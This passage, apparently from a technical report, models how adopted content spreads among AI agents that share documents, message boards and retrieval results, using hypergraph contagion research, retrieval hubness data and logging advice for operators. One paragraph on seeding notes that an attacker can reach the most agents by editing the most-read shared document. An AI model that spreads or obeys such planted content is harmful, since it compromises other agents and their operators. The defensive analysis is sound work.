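Uneven memberships make a jump less likely, because a few agents with very many memberships greatly increase ⟨m³⟩, which enters with a negative sign. In a comparison of two populations with the same ⟨m⟩ and ⟨m²⟩, the one with the larger ⟨m³⟩ lost its bistable region. If memberships follow a power law with an exponent between 3 and 4, an infinitely large population cannot have a discontinuous transition. Landry and Restrepo also find that uneven numbers of pairwise links can suppress a jump.

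### One large group in a thousand

Larger groups favour bistability when all groups have the same size, but St-Onge and colleagues show that adding a few very large groups can weaken it. In their example, every agent belongs to four groups and ν is 2.3. The transition is discontinuous when every group has four members, but becomes continuous when one group in a thousand has 15.

Solving their equations numerically gives these long-run infected fractions:

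| β/μ | All groups of 4 | One group in 1,000 has 15 members |
|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.03 | 0% | 2% |
| 0.05 | 0% | 4% |
| 0.06 | 0% | 7% |
| 0.07 | 0% or 44% | 48% |

When every group has four members, the infected fraction jumps from zero to 54 per cent at the invasion threshold, β/μ = 0.075. In the mixed population, the threshold is about 0.019, a quarter of that value. Above it, the infected fraction stays below 10 per cent over a wide range of β/μ, then climbs steeply but without a jump.

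The infection can survive in groups of 15 at infection rates far too low to sustain it in groups of any other size. At β/μ = 0.019, the last susceptible member of a group of 15 becomes infected at about eight times the recovery rate (0.019 × 14^2.3 = 0.019 × 433 ≈ 8.2), compared with about a quarter of the recovery rate in a group of four. Groups of 15 contain less than 0.4 per cent of all memberships but account for about 81 per cent of the reproduction number at the threshold.

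St-Onge and colleagues call this concentration of infection in the largest groups mesoscopic localization. It prevents bistability because the infection-free state becomes unstable while most of the population still cannot sustain the infection. The outbreak therefore cannot jump to a high level of infection, and it remains confined to the large groups and the agents around them. Only about 1.5 per cent of agents belong to a group of 15.

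Localization also occurs when group sizes follow a power law. For large ν, the invasion threshold is then proportional to n_max^(−ν), where n_max is the size of the largest group. With ν = 2, doubling n_max divides the threshold by four, even if groups that large are very rare.

### What localization implies for widely read documents

An introduction can fail even when the threshold is low. In the mixed population, at the invasion threshold, an infection that enters a group of 15 reaches ten infected members in only about 3 per cent of cases. But the average L(15) is about 73, because the few outbreaks that get that far last a long time and include many reinfections. In a large population with many such groups, some groups will have a large outbreak.

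The effect also depends on reinforcement. If a document infects at a constant rate β whenever at least one reader is infected, L(n) becomes (1 + β/μ)^(n−1) − 1. Adding the same groups of 15 then lowers the threshold only from 0.101 to 0.098. St-Onge and colleagues also find much weaker localization at ν = 0.5 than at ν = 1.5.

Without reinforcement, a large readership mainly makes the infection less likely to die out. If a message board infects each of its 1,200 readers at a constant rate while any of them is infected, the infected share settles at β/(μ + β), regardless of the number of readers. With β/μ = 0.05, this is 4.8 per cent, or 57 agents, who are very unlikely to all recover at the same time. In a group of four, the same rule gives an average of 0.2 infected agents, so the infection soon dies out.

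If nearly every agent reads the same document, localization no longer limits the damage. The large groups in the mixed population contained few agents in total, whereas a board that everyone reads exposes the whole population. With reinforcement, spread through such a board can be bistable, as in the earlier example of a population-wide hyperedge with an activation threshold. The result that a few large groups suppress bistability therefore applies to documents that are unusually popular within a team, not to a board that everyone reads.

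St-Onge and colleagues also assume that the infection function doesn't depend on n, which may exaggerate the role of large groups. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues note that people with influenza or SARS-CoV-2 infect a smaller share of their household contacts in larger households. Something similar could happen on a busy message board if each agent reads only some of the posts. To check this, an operator would have to measure adoption separately for documents with few readers and documents with many.

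### Seeding groups or individuals

The largest groups can also be the best place to start an outbreak. St-Onge and colleagues compare two ways of choosing a small number of agents to infect first so that the infected fraction initially grows as fast as possible. One method picks the agents that belong to the most groups. The other picks groups and decides how many members to infect in each.

If i members of a group of size n are infected, they infect the other n−i at a total rate of βi^ν(n−i). Dividing by i gives the return per seed, which is proportional to

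i^(ν−1)(n−i)

For ν = 1, the best choice is to put one seed in each of the largest groups. Reinforcement makes it better to concentrate the seeds. In a group of 20 with ν = 2, a single seed gives a return of 19, while ten seeds give a return of 100 each. With ν = 3, the best number of seeds is 13, and the return per seed is 62 times that of a single seed.

Which strategy works better depends on how uneven the memberships are. When both memberships and group sizes were fairly even, with averages of about five, choosing groups was better from ν ≈ 2 and up to 100 times as effective at ν ≈ 4. When a few agents had very many memberships but group sizes were even, choosing individuals was better up to ν ≈ 2.8. Uneven group sizes improved the group strategy's results again, especially with more seeds. When the two strategies performed about equally, the one that started faster did not always stay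 ahead.

Contagion can spread very slowly from random seeds when reinforcement is strong. In one example, β was three times the invasion threshold, but the largest groups typically had only a few infected members until about 50 average infection periods had passed. By about 80 periods, almost all members were infected in some of these groups and almost none in others. If the average infection period were five days, these groups would typically have few infections for about 250 days, and then infections would rise rapidly in one group after another.

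In the comparison, each agent takes the same effort to infect, which doesn't suit documents. Infecting ten people in a group means persuading each of them, but an attacker can expose every reader of a shared file with one edit. If one exposure is often enough for adoption, that edit can produce the concentrated seed that the group strategy requires. The attacker then infects the most agents per edit by targeting the document with the most readers, and the agents with the most memberships matter less.

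### How retrieval determines the size of a group

Permissions set an upper limit on a document's readership. When agents use a search index, the effective group is the set of agents whose queries return the document. Its size depends on what the agents ask, how the retriever ranks the results and how many results (k) it returns. Ten thousand agents may have access to a passage that the retriever never ranks in the top ten for any of their queries.

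Raising k from 10 to 20 doubles the number of results per query, so agents have more memberships and documents have more readers on average. But the additional exposures may be very unevenly distributed. Dense retrieval represents queries and passages as points in a space with hundreds of dimensions and returns the passages closest to the query. In such spaces, a few points tend to be close to very many others, which is known as hubness.

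The most common measure of hubness is the skewness of the k-occurrence N_k, according to *Down with the Hierarchy* (2024). Following earlier work, *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) defines N_k as the number of points that have a given point among their k nearest neighbours. For retrieval, N_k is the number of queries that return a given document in the top k. The skewness is zero if the distribution of N_k is symmetric and high if a few points have very large counts.

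Hubness generally grows with the number of dimensions. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) reports that the skewness and the Gini coefficient both rise. The Gini coefficient is 0 if all points have equal counts and approaches 1 if a single point has them all. The growth also depends on how the data is represented. In *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023), the skewness of random, normally distributed data rose from −0.10 at the lowest of three dimensionalities to 11.62 at the highest. After the researchers scaled all points to the same length, it rose only from 0.05 to 0.37.

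### How unevenly real systems return documents

Hubs also appear in real collections. In 2021, *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation* found that several systems for searching videos by text returned a few videos extremely often and others never. *MINER* (2026) describes an image search in which 8,231 queries each returned ten of 3,248 images. If the results had been spread evenly, each image would have appeared about 25 times, but the most frequently returned image appeared 212 times and 1.6 per cent never appeared.

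*HypRAG* (2026) measures hubness in text retrieval, using 6,980 queries and 100,000 passages from MS MARCO, a collection based on web searches. Each query returned ten passages, for a total of 69,800 results, so even random retrieval would have left about half the passages unread. The table adds this random baseline and the average count for passages that appeared at least once. "Pooling" merges the vectors of a passage's words into one.

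| Retrieval model | Skewness | Passages never returned | Average count if returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random retrieval (calculated) | 1.2 | 50% | 1.4 |
| Hyperbolic model, the paper's own pooling | 17.0 | 61.6% | 1.8 |
| Ordinary model, average pooling | 71.3 | 74.3% | 2.7 |
| Hyperbolic model, one summary vector | 141.4 | 97.5% | 27 |

Every row uses the same queries and passages, so changing only the retrieval model can turn a collection with many small readerships into one with a few large ones. The worst case may be unusual, since it comes from a variant that also performed poorly in the paper's other tests.

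*When Global Gating Is Enough* (Pathak and Sharma, 2026) gives figures that are easier to convert into numbers of readers. The study used 100,000 financial, medical and scientific texts and a standard retrieval model that returned 10 documents per query, so the average document appears in the results of 0.01 per cent of queries. Among the 1 per cent of documents returned most often, the median was 0.11 per cent of test queries and the 99th percentile was 0.29 per cent. General texts, such as definitions and overviews, were no more hub-like than random documents.

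As an illustration, suppose 1,200 agents search this collection and each query has these probabilities of returning a given document, independently of the others:

| Document | Share of queries | Readers after 1 query per agent | Readers after 50 queries per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.01% | 0.12 | 6 |
| Median of the top 1% | 0.11% | 1.3 | 64 |
| 99th percentile of the top 1% | 0.29% | 3.5 | 162 |

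The natural hubs in this collection have many readers, but none comes close to reaching every agent. Agents that work on similar tasks send similar queries, which could produce much larger readerships. If an operator's template makes every agent search for the same onboarding instructions, each of the top ten results has 1,200 readers, whether or not it is a hub.

Dense retrieval isn't necessarily more uneven than keyword search. In *T-Retrievability*, Chang, Meng and Ganguly (2025) ran 101,093 real queries on 8.8 million passages and scored each passage by how often and how highly it ranked in the top 100. The Gini coefficient of the scores was 0.473 for BM25, a keyword method, and 0.399 for a dense model. The researchers note that some passages are relevant to more queries than others, so part of the inequality doesn't come from the retriever. Within groups of related queries, the average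 coefficients were 0.288 for BM25 and 0.297 for the dense model. These values are useful only for comparing methods, because even random retrieval would give more than 0.5 if the calculation included passages that no query returned.

### From query counts to readers

A document's k-occurrence can overstate its readership. If one agent sends 40 similar queries, a passage may have a count of 40 and a single reader. *Improving Content Retrievability in Search with Controllable Query Generation* (2023) comes closer to counting readers by weighting each query by the number of users who issued it:

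r(e) = Σ o_q · f(e,q)

Here o_q is the number of users who issued query q, and f(e,q) is 1 if item e ranks high enough in the results and 0 otherwise. The sum still counts a user twice if two of that user's queries return the same item. To find n, an operator has to list the distinct agents whose contexts contained the document.

For agents that share a workspace, the available figures are mostly single numbers, such as the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board in OpenAI's package cache and the mean group size of 9.93 on Moltbook. A mean alone is not enough to calculate the invasion threshold. Ten documents with ten readers each have the same mean as nine documents with one reader each and a tenth with 91, but an infected agent that writes to one of its documents at random exposes nine others in the first case and, on average, about 82 in the second.

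These retrieval studies also don't establish that readerships follow a power law, because they report skewness, Gini coefficients or maximum counts, which don't determine the shape of the distribution. St-Onge and colleagues assume power laws in most of their calculations on uneven groups. They describe the memberships in their co-authorship data as approximately a power law with an exponent of 2.3, while the group sizes are more even.

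*Structural Patterns and Generative Models of Real-world Hypergraphs* (2020) tested whether a power law, a truncated power law or a lognormal distribution fitted the number of neighbours per node better than an exponential distribution did. It found evidence of heavy tails in every data set. Because the comparison was with the exponential, the results don't show that a power law fits better than a lognormal distribution. They also describe the number of neighbours per node, which is not the number of readers per document.

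For an operator, knowing which documents have the most readers may matter more than the exact shape of the tail. Under strong reinforcement, the largest groups of readers dominate the invasion threshold, and the operator can identify their documents from access logs without fitting a distribution.

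## How overlap between readerships changes the spread

The equations of St-Onge and colleagues leave out overlap, which occurs when agents read several of the same documents or also send each other direct messages. Overlap changes the epidemic threshold and the size of any jump, even if every document keeps the same number of readers.

### What the closure assumption adds

A simplicial complex has the most overlap possible. Its closure rule requires every smaller group within a group to be included too, so a document with ten readers adds 1,012 smaller groups, 45 of them pairs. In *Nesting Controls Phase Transitions in Higher-Order Contagion*, Maia, Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues (2026) consider strict closure unrealistic for networks with large groups because few real networks contain enough of the smaller groups it requires.

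The added pairs matter because infection can spread through them. Suppose A is infected and shares a group with B and C, where a member is at risk only when the other two are both infected. If A can also infect B directly, for example in a private message, the group soon has two infected members and C is at risk. Without that link, B has to catch the infection elsewhere, which is very unlikely while infection is rare.

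The mean-field equation for pairs and triangles misses this effect, because its threshold is λ = 1 whatever the group rate. Burgio, Gómez and Arenas (2023), in *A triadic approximation reveals the role of interaction overlap on the spread*, derive more accurate equations that track the joint state of three agents. For a simplicial complex in which every agent belongs to k triangles, their threshold condition simplifies to

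(k − 1)·β(2 + 2β + β_Δ) = 1

where β is the pair rate and β_Δ the group rate, both divided by the recovery rate. This has the same form as the invasion condition for groups, with k − 1 other groups per agent. The group rate appears only in a product with β, so groups help a small outbreak only if pairs inside them can transmit.

The table compares two populations. In both, every agent has six pair links, arranged in three triangles, and belongs to three groups of three. In one population the groups coincide with the triangles, and in the other they join agents that have no pair links with each other.

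| Group rate β_Δ | Threshold for β, groups elsewhere | Threshold for β, groups on the triangles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.207 | 0.207 |
| 1 | 0.207 | 0.151 |
| 4 | 0.207 | 0.081 |
| 10 | 0.207 | 0.041 |

Overlap can also hinder the spread by reducing the number of distinct contacts each agent has, from twelve when the groups lie elsewhere to six when they lie on the triangles. Burgio and colleagues find larger outbreaks without overlap when transmission is well above the threshold, because fewer transmission routes lead to agents that are already infected. Their simulations on random hypergraphs with 5,000 nodes agree with the equations. The same pattern appears in hypergraphs they built from contacts at a conference and on a university campus, although these violate the theory's assumptions.

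Wrongly assuming closure for a shared file could thus make a small outbreak look too dangerous and a large one too limited. The error depends on the infection function f. A triangle with pair links behaves like a single group with f(1) = β and f(2) = 2β + β_Δ. If one contaminated source is sometimes enough to infect a reader, the document already allows pairwise infection, so closure adds a new route only if f(1) is zero.

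### Uneven numbers of links and groups

Pairs and groups also compete as routes of infection, and Landry and Restrepo show that the outcome depends on which agents have many pair links and which belong to many groups. Hubs, the agents with many pair links, can sustain an infection without reinforcement, so it becomes established gradually before the groups can produce a jump.

If groups form independently of pair links, a more uneven distribution of links raises the group rate needed for bistability. If agents with many links also belong to many groups, these hubs help the spread through both links and groups, and the required group rate barely changes. Landry and Restrepo confirmed this in simulations with 10,000 nodes averaging 100 links each, using one fairly even distribution of links and two power laws.

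A smaller example shows the size of the effect. On average, each agent has four links and belongs to four groups of three. The pair rate is λ and the group rate is λ_Δ, both rescaled as before. The first three rows use Landry and Restrepo's formulas, and the last comes from solving the same type of mean-field equations with uneven groups.

| Links and groups | Threshold for λ | λ_Δ needed for bistability |
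|---|---|---|
| All agents have 4 links and 4 groups | 1 | 1 |
| Half have 2 links and half have 6, with group numbers to match | 0.8 | 0.90 |
| Half have 2 links and half have 6, with groups independent of links | 0.8 | 1.75 |
| All have 4 links, but a tenth of the agents hold all the group memberships | 1 | 0.31 |

The last row illustrates the converse, that uneven group membership promotes explosive transitions. Landry and Restrepo state this in their discussion without a calculation. Infection in the small, heavily connected core can sustain itself through groups long before groups have much effect on the average agent.

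In *Disentangling the Role of Heterogeneity and Hyperedge Overlap in Explosive Contagion*, Malizia, Guzmán and colleagues (2025) simulated an SIR model on hypergraphs with 10,000 nodes, about 12 links and nine groups of three per node, and no overlap between links and groups. When memberships were moderately uneven, the final size of the epidemic rose smoothly at the pair threshold and again at a higher pair rate, where the groups became active. When memberships were very uneven, the second rise became abrupt.

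St-Onge and colleagues found instead that uneven memberships make a jump less likely, apparently because their model uses a different transmission rule. In their model, a group can transmit with only one infected member, so an agent in many groups is also a hub for simple contagion. In the models of Landry and Restrepo and of Malizia and colleagues, a group transmits only when all its other members are infected. For shared documents, uneven reading should therefore favour a jump only if a single contaminated source rarely infects an agent.

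### Measuring overlap and nesting

Malizia and colleagues measure the overlap between links and groups of three with

α = (pairs inside groups of three that are also links) / (all pairs inside groups of three)

The overlap measure is 0 if no pair within a group has a link of its own and 1 in a simplicial complex. The nesting coefficient of Maia and colleagues extends this to larger groups. It divides the number of groups of a given smaller size inside a group by the largest number that could fit.

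In the earlier example, agents A, B, C and D read a report; C, D and E read a board; and E and F read a passage. If E, F and G also read a log, the board and the log contain six pairs of readers. Only EF has a document of its own, the passage, so α is 1/6. The nesting coefficient for pairs is 1/3 for the log and zero for the board and the report. If each pair of the board's readers also exchanged private messages, the board's coefficient would rise to 1.

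Two further studies vary nesting directly: *Nested hyperedges promote the onset of collective transitions but suppress explosive behavior* (Malizia, Guzmán and colleagues, 2026) and *Optimality in group-driven social dynamics on hypergraphs* (Kim, Lee and Goh, 2026). In all four studies below, a group can infect a member only when all its other members are infected.

| Study | Model and network | Group rate λ_Δ | Pair threshold as nesting increases | Jump as nesting increases |
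|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malizia and colleagues, 2025 | SIR; random (11.8 links, 2.9 groups) and scale-free (12 links, 9 groups) | 3 for the threshold, 15 for explosive growth | Falls | Remains |
| Malizia and colleagues, 2026 | SIS; regular (5 links, 2 groups) | 3 | Falls | Shrinks, then disappears |
| Maia and colleagues | SIS; random, about 8 links, groups of up to 6 | Varied | Falls | Shrinks |
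| Kim and colleagues | SIR; regular (6 links, 3 groups) | 3 | Falls, then rises; lowest near 0.5 | No jump at any level |

### Why nesting weakens the jump

A jump requires groups to stay inactive while infection is rare and then add strongly to the spread once infection is common. Nesting disrupts both conditions. Pairs inside a group activate it early, which lowers the threshold. Later, the pair and group routes lead to the same few agents, so the group adds less to the spread.

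In the 2026 model of Malizia and colleagues, with five links per agent, the threshold without nesting is λ = 1.25. With full nesting and λ_Δ = 3, the formula of Burgio and colleagues gives a lower threshold of about 0.94. Bistability requires λ_Δ above 0.64 without nesting, and the required value rises with nesting. In simulations with 3,000 nodes at λ_Δ = 3, the bistable region was smaller at α = 0.5 than with no nesting (α = 0), and the transition was continuous with full nesting (α = 1).

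To extend the result to larger groups, Maia and colleagues started with a simplicial complex of 10,000 nodes and swapped members between groups of equal size. This reduced nesting while preserving group sizes and the number of groups each node belonged to. Their scaled measure of the bistable range rose from 0.07 with full nesting to 0.94 with almost none. They also found that nesting among the smaller groups lowers the threshold most, while how nesting is distributed across group sizes has little effect on bistability.

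They also measured nesting in real data. The average coefficient was 0.04 and 0.08 in two collections of online discussion threads, 0.66 and 0.68 in two collections of emails, and 0.94 for contacts in a high school. If agents' message boards resemble the discussion threads, simplicial models would considerably overestimate their nesting. In simulations, contagion had a much wider bistable range on the threads than on the school contacts. However, these are human networks, and agents on a team may exchange far more direct messages than strangers on a forum do.

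The 2025 study by Malizia and colleagues concludes that overlap changes explosive spread without suppressing it. Without overlap, pairwise infections had to build up before the groups became active, while with full overlap, pairwise and group infections began to rise together. The group rate, which was 15 in the 2025 runs, probably explains part of the difference from the 2026 result. Even in the 2026 model, bistability persisted under full nesting when λ_Δ was 4. The agents in the 2025 runs also had about 12 links instead of five, and the 2026 study finds that nesting matters less as the number of links grows. The change from SIR to SIS is a less likely explanation, because the 2025 study reports the same effects of overlap in SIS simulations.

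### When partial nesting spreads best

Kim and colleagues found the lowest threshold at a moderate amount of nesting, which is harder to reconcile with the other results. In their network, each agent has six links and belongs to three groups of three. With full nesting, all six links lie inside the agent's groups, so none leads to another group. With half nesting, three links act as bridges to other groups, and the links inside groups still help to activate those groups. Simulations with a million nodes support the result for the SIR model.

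The best amount of nesting depends on whether bridges or active groups are scarcer. With 12 links per agent, six bridges remain even under full nesting, and full nesting gives the lowest threshold. The threshold also fell steadily in the 2025 study, but the random network there had almost 12 links per agent, so the result is compatible with an optimum in sparser networks. Kim and colleagues add that the 2025 approximation misses the optimum when applied to their network.

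A high group rate also favours full nesting. In the SIS version with six links and three groups, full nesting becomes best once λ_Δ reaches about 2.2, which fits the 2026 study's results at λ_Δ = 3. The SIS optimum is less certain at lower group rates because it comes from equations that wrongly predict an optimum even when groups do not transmit at all, as the researchers acknowledge.

Burgio and colleagues found no optimum because they held the pair network fixed and moved only the groups, so adding overlap never removed a bridge. Similarly, if an operator lets the readers of a file message each other in addition to their existing contacts, the change can only make an outbreak easier to start. If the new messages replace contacts with other teams, the change could make an outbreak either easier or harder to start.

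### When an infection needs two shared readers

Overlap can also determine whether an infection spreads from one document's readers to another's. In *Higher-order components dictate higher-order contagion dynamics in hypergraphs*, Kim and Goh (2024) connect two groups only if the groups share at least m members. Groups linked by these connections form an m-th-order component, which is higher-order if m is at least 2.

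The four documents of the example have these numbers of shared readers, with each document's own readership on the diagonal:

| | Report | Board | Passage | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Report** | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Board** | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **Passage** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Log** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

If one shared reader is enough to connect two documents, all four form a single component. If two shared readers are required, the documents form two components, one with the report and the board and the other with the passage and the log.

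Suppose an agent adopts the content only when at least two other readers of the same document are infected, and nobody recovers. All four readers of the report start out infected. C and D then infect E through the board. E is the only infected reader of the log, so F and G stay uninfected. The passage can never transmit under this rule because it has only two readers. The outbreak ends with five of the seven agents infected.

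If D also reads the log, the board and the log share two readers, D and E. Together they infect F and G, so the outbreak reaches all seven agents. If D did not read the log, the outbreak would still reach all seven if one source were enough to infect an agent, or if F were infected separately, because E and F could then infect G. If agents can recover, D and E must be infected at the same time to infect F and G, so the outbreak can fail to spread even when the documents share two readers.

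Kim and Goh tested the idea on a hypergraph of 1.9 million computer scientists and their joint papers, and on contacts among 327 high-school students. Infection could spread within a group only if at least two members were infected, and it started with all members of one random group. It spread widely in both real hypergraphs once the infection rate was high enough. It did not spread, even at much higher rates, in randomised versions that kept the group sizes and the number of groups per person but had no large second-order component.

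In the randomised school data, the outcome depended on how many students were infected at the start. When all of them were, the infection could persist because many groups already had two infected members from separate sources. A lack of shared pairs therefore stops an infection from spreading out of one group, but an infection that is already widespread can still persist. In 15 of 17 real hypergraphs, the largest second-order component, a set of groups linked by shared pairs, contained more than a tenth of the nodes.

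### What an agent system would have to log

To measure these structures, an operator needs a log of actual reading with the following data:

| Quantity | Data required |
|---|---|
| Group sizes and hyperdegrees | The agent, document version and time for each text that enters a context |
| Shared readers | The same agent identifiers across all files, boards and retrieval stores |
| Nesting | Direct messages and documents with few readers, including everyone who received them |
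| Connections active at the same time | When each agent adopts the content and when it recovers |

The operator can then build a separate incidence table for each time window and count the readers that each pair of documents shares. The window should match how long agents retain what they read. A table covering a whole year may link two documents even though their shared readers had long forgotten one before they opened the other.

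Missing records greatly affect these counts. If a log has an independent 80 per cent chance of capturing each read, a shared reader has a 64 per cent chance of appearing under both documents. When two documents have exactly two shared readers, the log records both readers under both documents in only 41 per cent of cases, so an incomplete log can make a connected higher-order component appear as separate pieces. Using permissions instead of logs causes the opposite error, because it connects documents through agents that never opened them.

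## When a pairwise graph gives the same prediction

Logging every reader of every document is worth the effort only if a graph of the agents alone would give a different prediction from the hypergraph. If the infection function is linear, the graph always gives the same prediction. With other functions, whether the predictions differ depends on what an operator wants to predict.

### The linear case

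Let X_l be 1 if agent l is infected and 0 otherwise, and let I_jh be 1 if agent j reads document h. If f(i) = i, each document infects agent j at a rate β times the number of its other readers that are infected. Adding up the documents gives

rate for j = β Σ_h I_jh Σ_(l≠j) I_lh X_l

Changing the order of the two sums gives

rate for j = β Σ_(l≠j) (Σ_h I_jh I_lh) X_l = β Σ_(l≠j) W_jl X_l

The sum in brackets counts the documents that j and l share, which is the entry W_jl of the matrix I·Iᵀ. The last expression is the infection rate on an ordinary graph whose links have these counts as weights. Recovery works the same way in both models, so the two models have the same rates in every state and therefore give the same predictions. Higham and de Kergorlay note this equivalence when they introduce their model. If documents have different transmission rates, the weight of a link is the sum of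 the rates of the shared documents.

The table shows a simple check using the report read by A, B, C and D. It gives the total rate, in units of β, at which the report infects its susceptible readers. On the projection, this rate is the number of links between infected and susceptible readers.

| Infected readers | Projection | Linear f | At least one | Threshold of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 3 × 0 = 0 |
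| 2 | 4 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 |

A pairwise graph with fixed weights gives the same prediction only if the infection rate f(i) is proportional to i, the number of other readers infected. When one other reader is infected, its link must supply the rate f(1). When i readers are infected, their links supply i·f(1) in total, so f(i) must equal i·f(1). The review *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (Pérez-Reche, 2026) gives the same condition for contagion without recovery.

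The graph also needs weights. Agents C and D share both the report and the board, so a graph with a single unweighted link between them halves the risk that one poses to the other. In *Transformability Reveals the Interplay of Dynamics Across Different Network Orders* (2025), Xie, Li and colleagues separate this error from the effect of a nonlinear f. They simulated contagion on contact data from a primary school and a high school and measured how unpredictable the agents' states were over time. The missing weights and the nonlinear f together accounted for roughly the whole difference in unpredictability between the hypergraph and the unweighted graph.

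For a shared document, f is close to linear only if an operator cleans the document often. In the projection, two infected writers are always twice as risky as one, so it overestimates spread through long-lived files, even when a single exposure is enough to infect a reader.

While infection is rare, only f(1) matters, so a weighted projection with rate f(1) is a good approximation for any f. The approximation becomes less accurate if a second member of the same group soon becomes infected, as in very large groups or groups whose members also have direct links.

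### Weights that change with every infection

A graph can reproduce a nonlinear rule exactly if its weights can depend on the current state. *Reducibility of higher-order to pairwise interactions* (Llabrés, Toral and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a family of opinion models. In these models, unlike in SIS, other agents influence an agent's switches in both directions between two states. At each step, a random agent picks one of its m groups at random and switches state with probability f(φ), where φ is the share of the group's other members in the opposite state.

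In the pairwise version, the agent picks one neighbour and copies its state. The probability of picking a given neighbour is the weight of the link. Each shared group contributes

f(φ)/(m·n_opp) to the link with a neighbour in the opposite state

(1 − f(φ))/(m·n_same) to the link with a neighbour in the same state

where n_opp and n_same are the numbers of such neighbours in the group. All the neighbours in the opposite state together receive f(φ)/m, which is exactly the probability that the agent picks this group and switches. The construction requires f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1, because an agent that copies a neighbour never switches when everyone agrees with it and always switches when everyone disagrees.

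Agent A reads only the report, so m = 1. Suppose that A is uninfected and f(φ) = φ²:

| Infected readers | Probability that A switches | Weight of each link to an infected reader | Weight of each link to an uninfected reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1/9 | 1/9 | 4/9 |
| B and C | 4/9 | 2/9 | 5/9 |
| B, C and D | 1 | 1/3 | None left |

The weight of A's link to B doubles when C becomes infected, although neither A nor B has changed. To calculate the weight, a modeller needs to know which groups A and B share, how many groups A belongs to, and the current state of every member of the shared groups. The weights therefore contain the same information as the hypergraph, so using the graph doesn't reduce the data needed. Pérez-Reche describes such constructions as moving the group effect rather than removing it.

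If f(φ) = φ, all three links in the table have a constant weight of 1/3. In general, a group of n members contributes 1/(m(n−1)), so even constant weights differ from a count of shared groups. Agent C, which reads the report and the board, has weights of 1/6 for A and B, 5/12 for D and 1/4 for E. The links are also directed, since A picks C with probability 1/3 but C picks A with probability 1/6. This differs from SIS because an agent consults one group per step, so joining another group doesn't increase its total exposure.

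For some averages, even an unweighted graph is enough. In Llabrés and colleagues' simulations of the linear rule on random hypergraphs, an unweighted graph gave the same level of disagreement and the same time to consensus as the hypergraph. For f(φ) = φ², they tried an unweighted graph on which agents respond to the squared share of opposing neighbours. It predicted the level of disagreement well when agents had many neighbours, but it was systematically wrong about how disagreement declined over time.

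### Identical projections, different infections

With fixed weights, two hypergraphs can have the same projection and still put different agents at risk. Liu and Schaposnik (2026), in *Higher-Order Co-Infection on Hypergraphs*, give an example with six nodes and four groups of three. Here the nodes are agents 1 to 6 and the groups are documents:

| | Readers of the four documents |
|---|---|
| First collection | 1, 2, 3 · 1, 4, 5 · 2, 4, 6 · 3, 5, 6 |
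| Second collection | 1, 2, 4 · 1, 3, 5 · 2, 3, 6 · 4, 5, 6 |

In both collections, the same twelve pairs of agents share exactly one document, and the other three pairs (1 and 6, 2 and 5, 3 and 4) share none. The weighted projections are therefore identical.

Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 are infected, and a document infects a reader only if both of its other readers are infected. In the first collection, the three infected agents all read the same document and no other document has two infected readers, so agents 4, 5 and 6 have zero probability of infection. In the second collection, agents 4, 5 and 6 each read a document with two infected readers, so each becomes infected in the next step with probability 1 − exp(−β_h), where β_h is the document's transmission rate. If β_h is 0.1, this probability is 9.5 per cent. With linear transmission, the two collections would give the same result, because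 each susceptible agent is linked to two infected agents in the shared projection.

The example concerns individual agents, not average spread. Liu and Schaposnik point out that swapping labels 3 and 4 turns one collection into the other. So if the first infected agents are chosen at random, both collections produce the same distribution of outbreak sizes. An operator who knows which agents are infected and wants to warn those likely to be infected next still needs the readership lists.

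Average spread can also differ when documents of different sizes have the same projection, as the report and the six two-reader files do. If a reader becomes infected only when at least two other readers of the same document are infected, the report can spread an infection but none of the six files can.

### Fitting a graph to one outcome

Whether a simpler model is good enough depends on the purpose. Pérez-Reche calls a model reducible only with respect to three choices: which simpler models are allowed, what they must reproduce, and how large an error is acceptable. A pairwise graph can predict the long-run infected fraction accurately enough but not the chance of an outbreak.

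For example, the simplicial model with λ = 0.8 and λ_Δ = 2.5 has an infected state at 53 per cent of agents, where the effective transmission rate is λ + λ_Δρ = 2.12. An ordinary SIS model with a constant rate of 2.12 settles at the same level. But if 1 per cent of agents are infected at the start, the simplicial model has 0.82 new infections per recovery and the outbreak dies out, while the SIS model has 2.10 and the outbreak grows.

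*When higher-order interactions matter* (Arenas, Battiston and Gabrielli, 2026) discusses a simulation study by Tan and colleagues. In that study, a constant pairwise rate closely reproduced the long-run infection levels of a higher-order model, but not how infection levels changed before then. Matching both required a rate that changed over time, and the approximation was less accurate when the hypergraph was uneven.

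Liu and Schaposnik tested fitted graphs on networks of 800 people with 1,600 groups of three. Their model has two pathogens, each of which spreads through pairs and through groups whose other two members both carry it. Transmission is even stronger when two such groups share another member. They fitted three kinds of graph projections on four networks to roughly match the share of people with at least one pathogen after 200 steps, then ran each model 30 times on six other networks.

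The fitted graphs again predicted this share well, with averages of 69.4 to 69.8 per cent compared with 67.8 per cent in the full model. But all their runs ended with at least 5 per cent infected, the threshold for an outbreak, compared with only 85.6 per cent of the full model's runs. Over the last 50 steps, the graphs also overestimated the share of people with both pathogens by about six percentage points. Adding weights for shared groups did not solve the problem.

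The fitted rates explain the excess outbreaks. In the full model, pairs transmit at a rate of 0.005, about 0.71 times the mean-field threshold for these networks. To reach the same final level without groups, the unweighted graph needed a rate of 0.017, about 2.4 times the threshold. Outbreaks in the full model depended on how many people were infected at the start. In a related experiment without the extra effect of overlapping groups, the probability of an outbreak rose from about 14 per cent when each pathogen started in 0.5 per cent of people to 89 per cent when each started in 4 per cent. An operator who fits a graph to an established infection among agents could likewise overestimate how easily the next one will start.

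### When all members of a group change together

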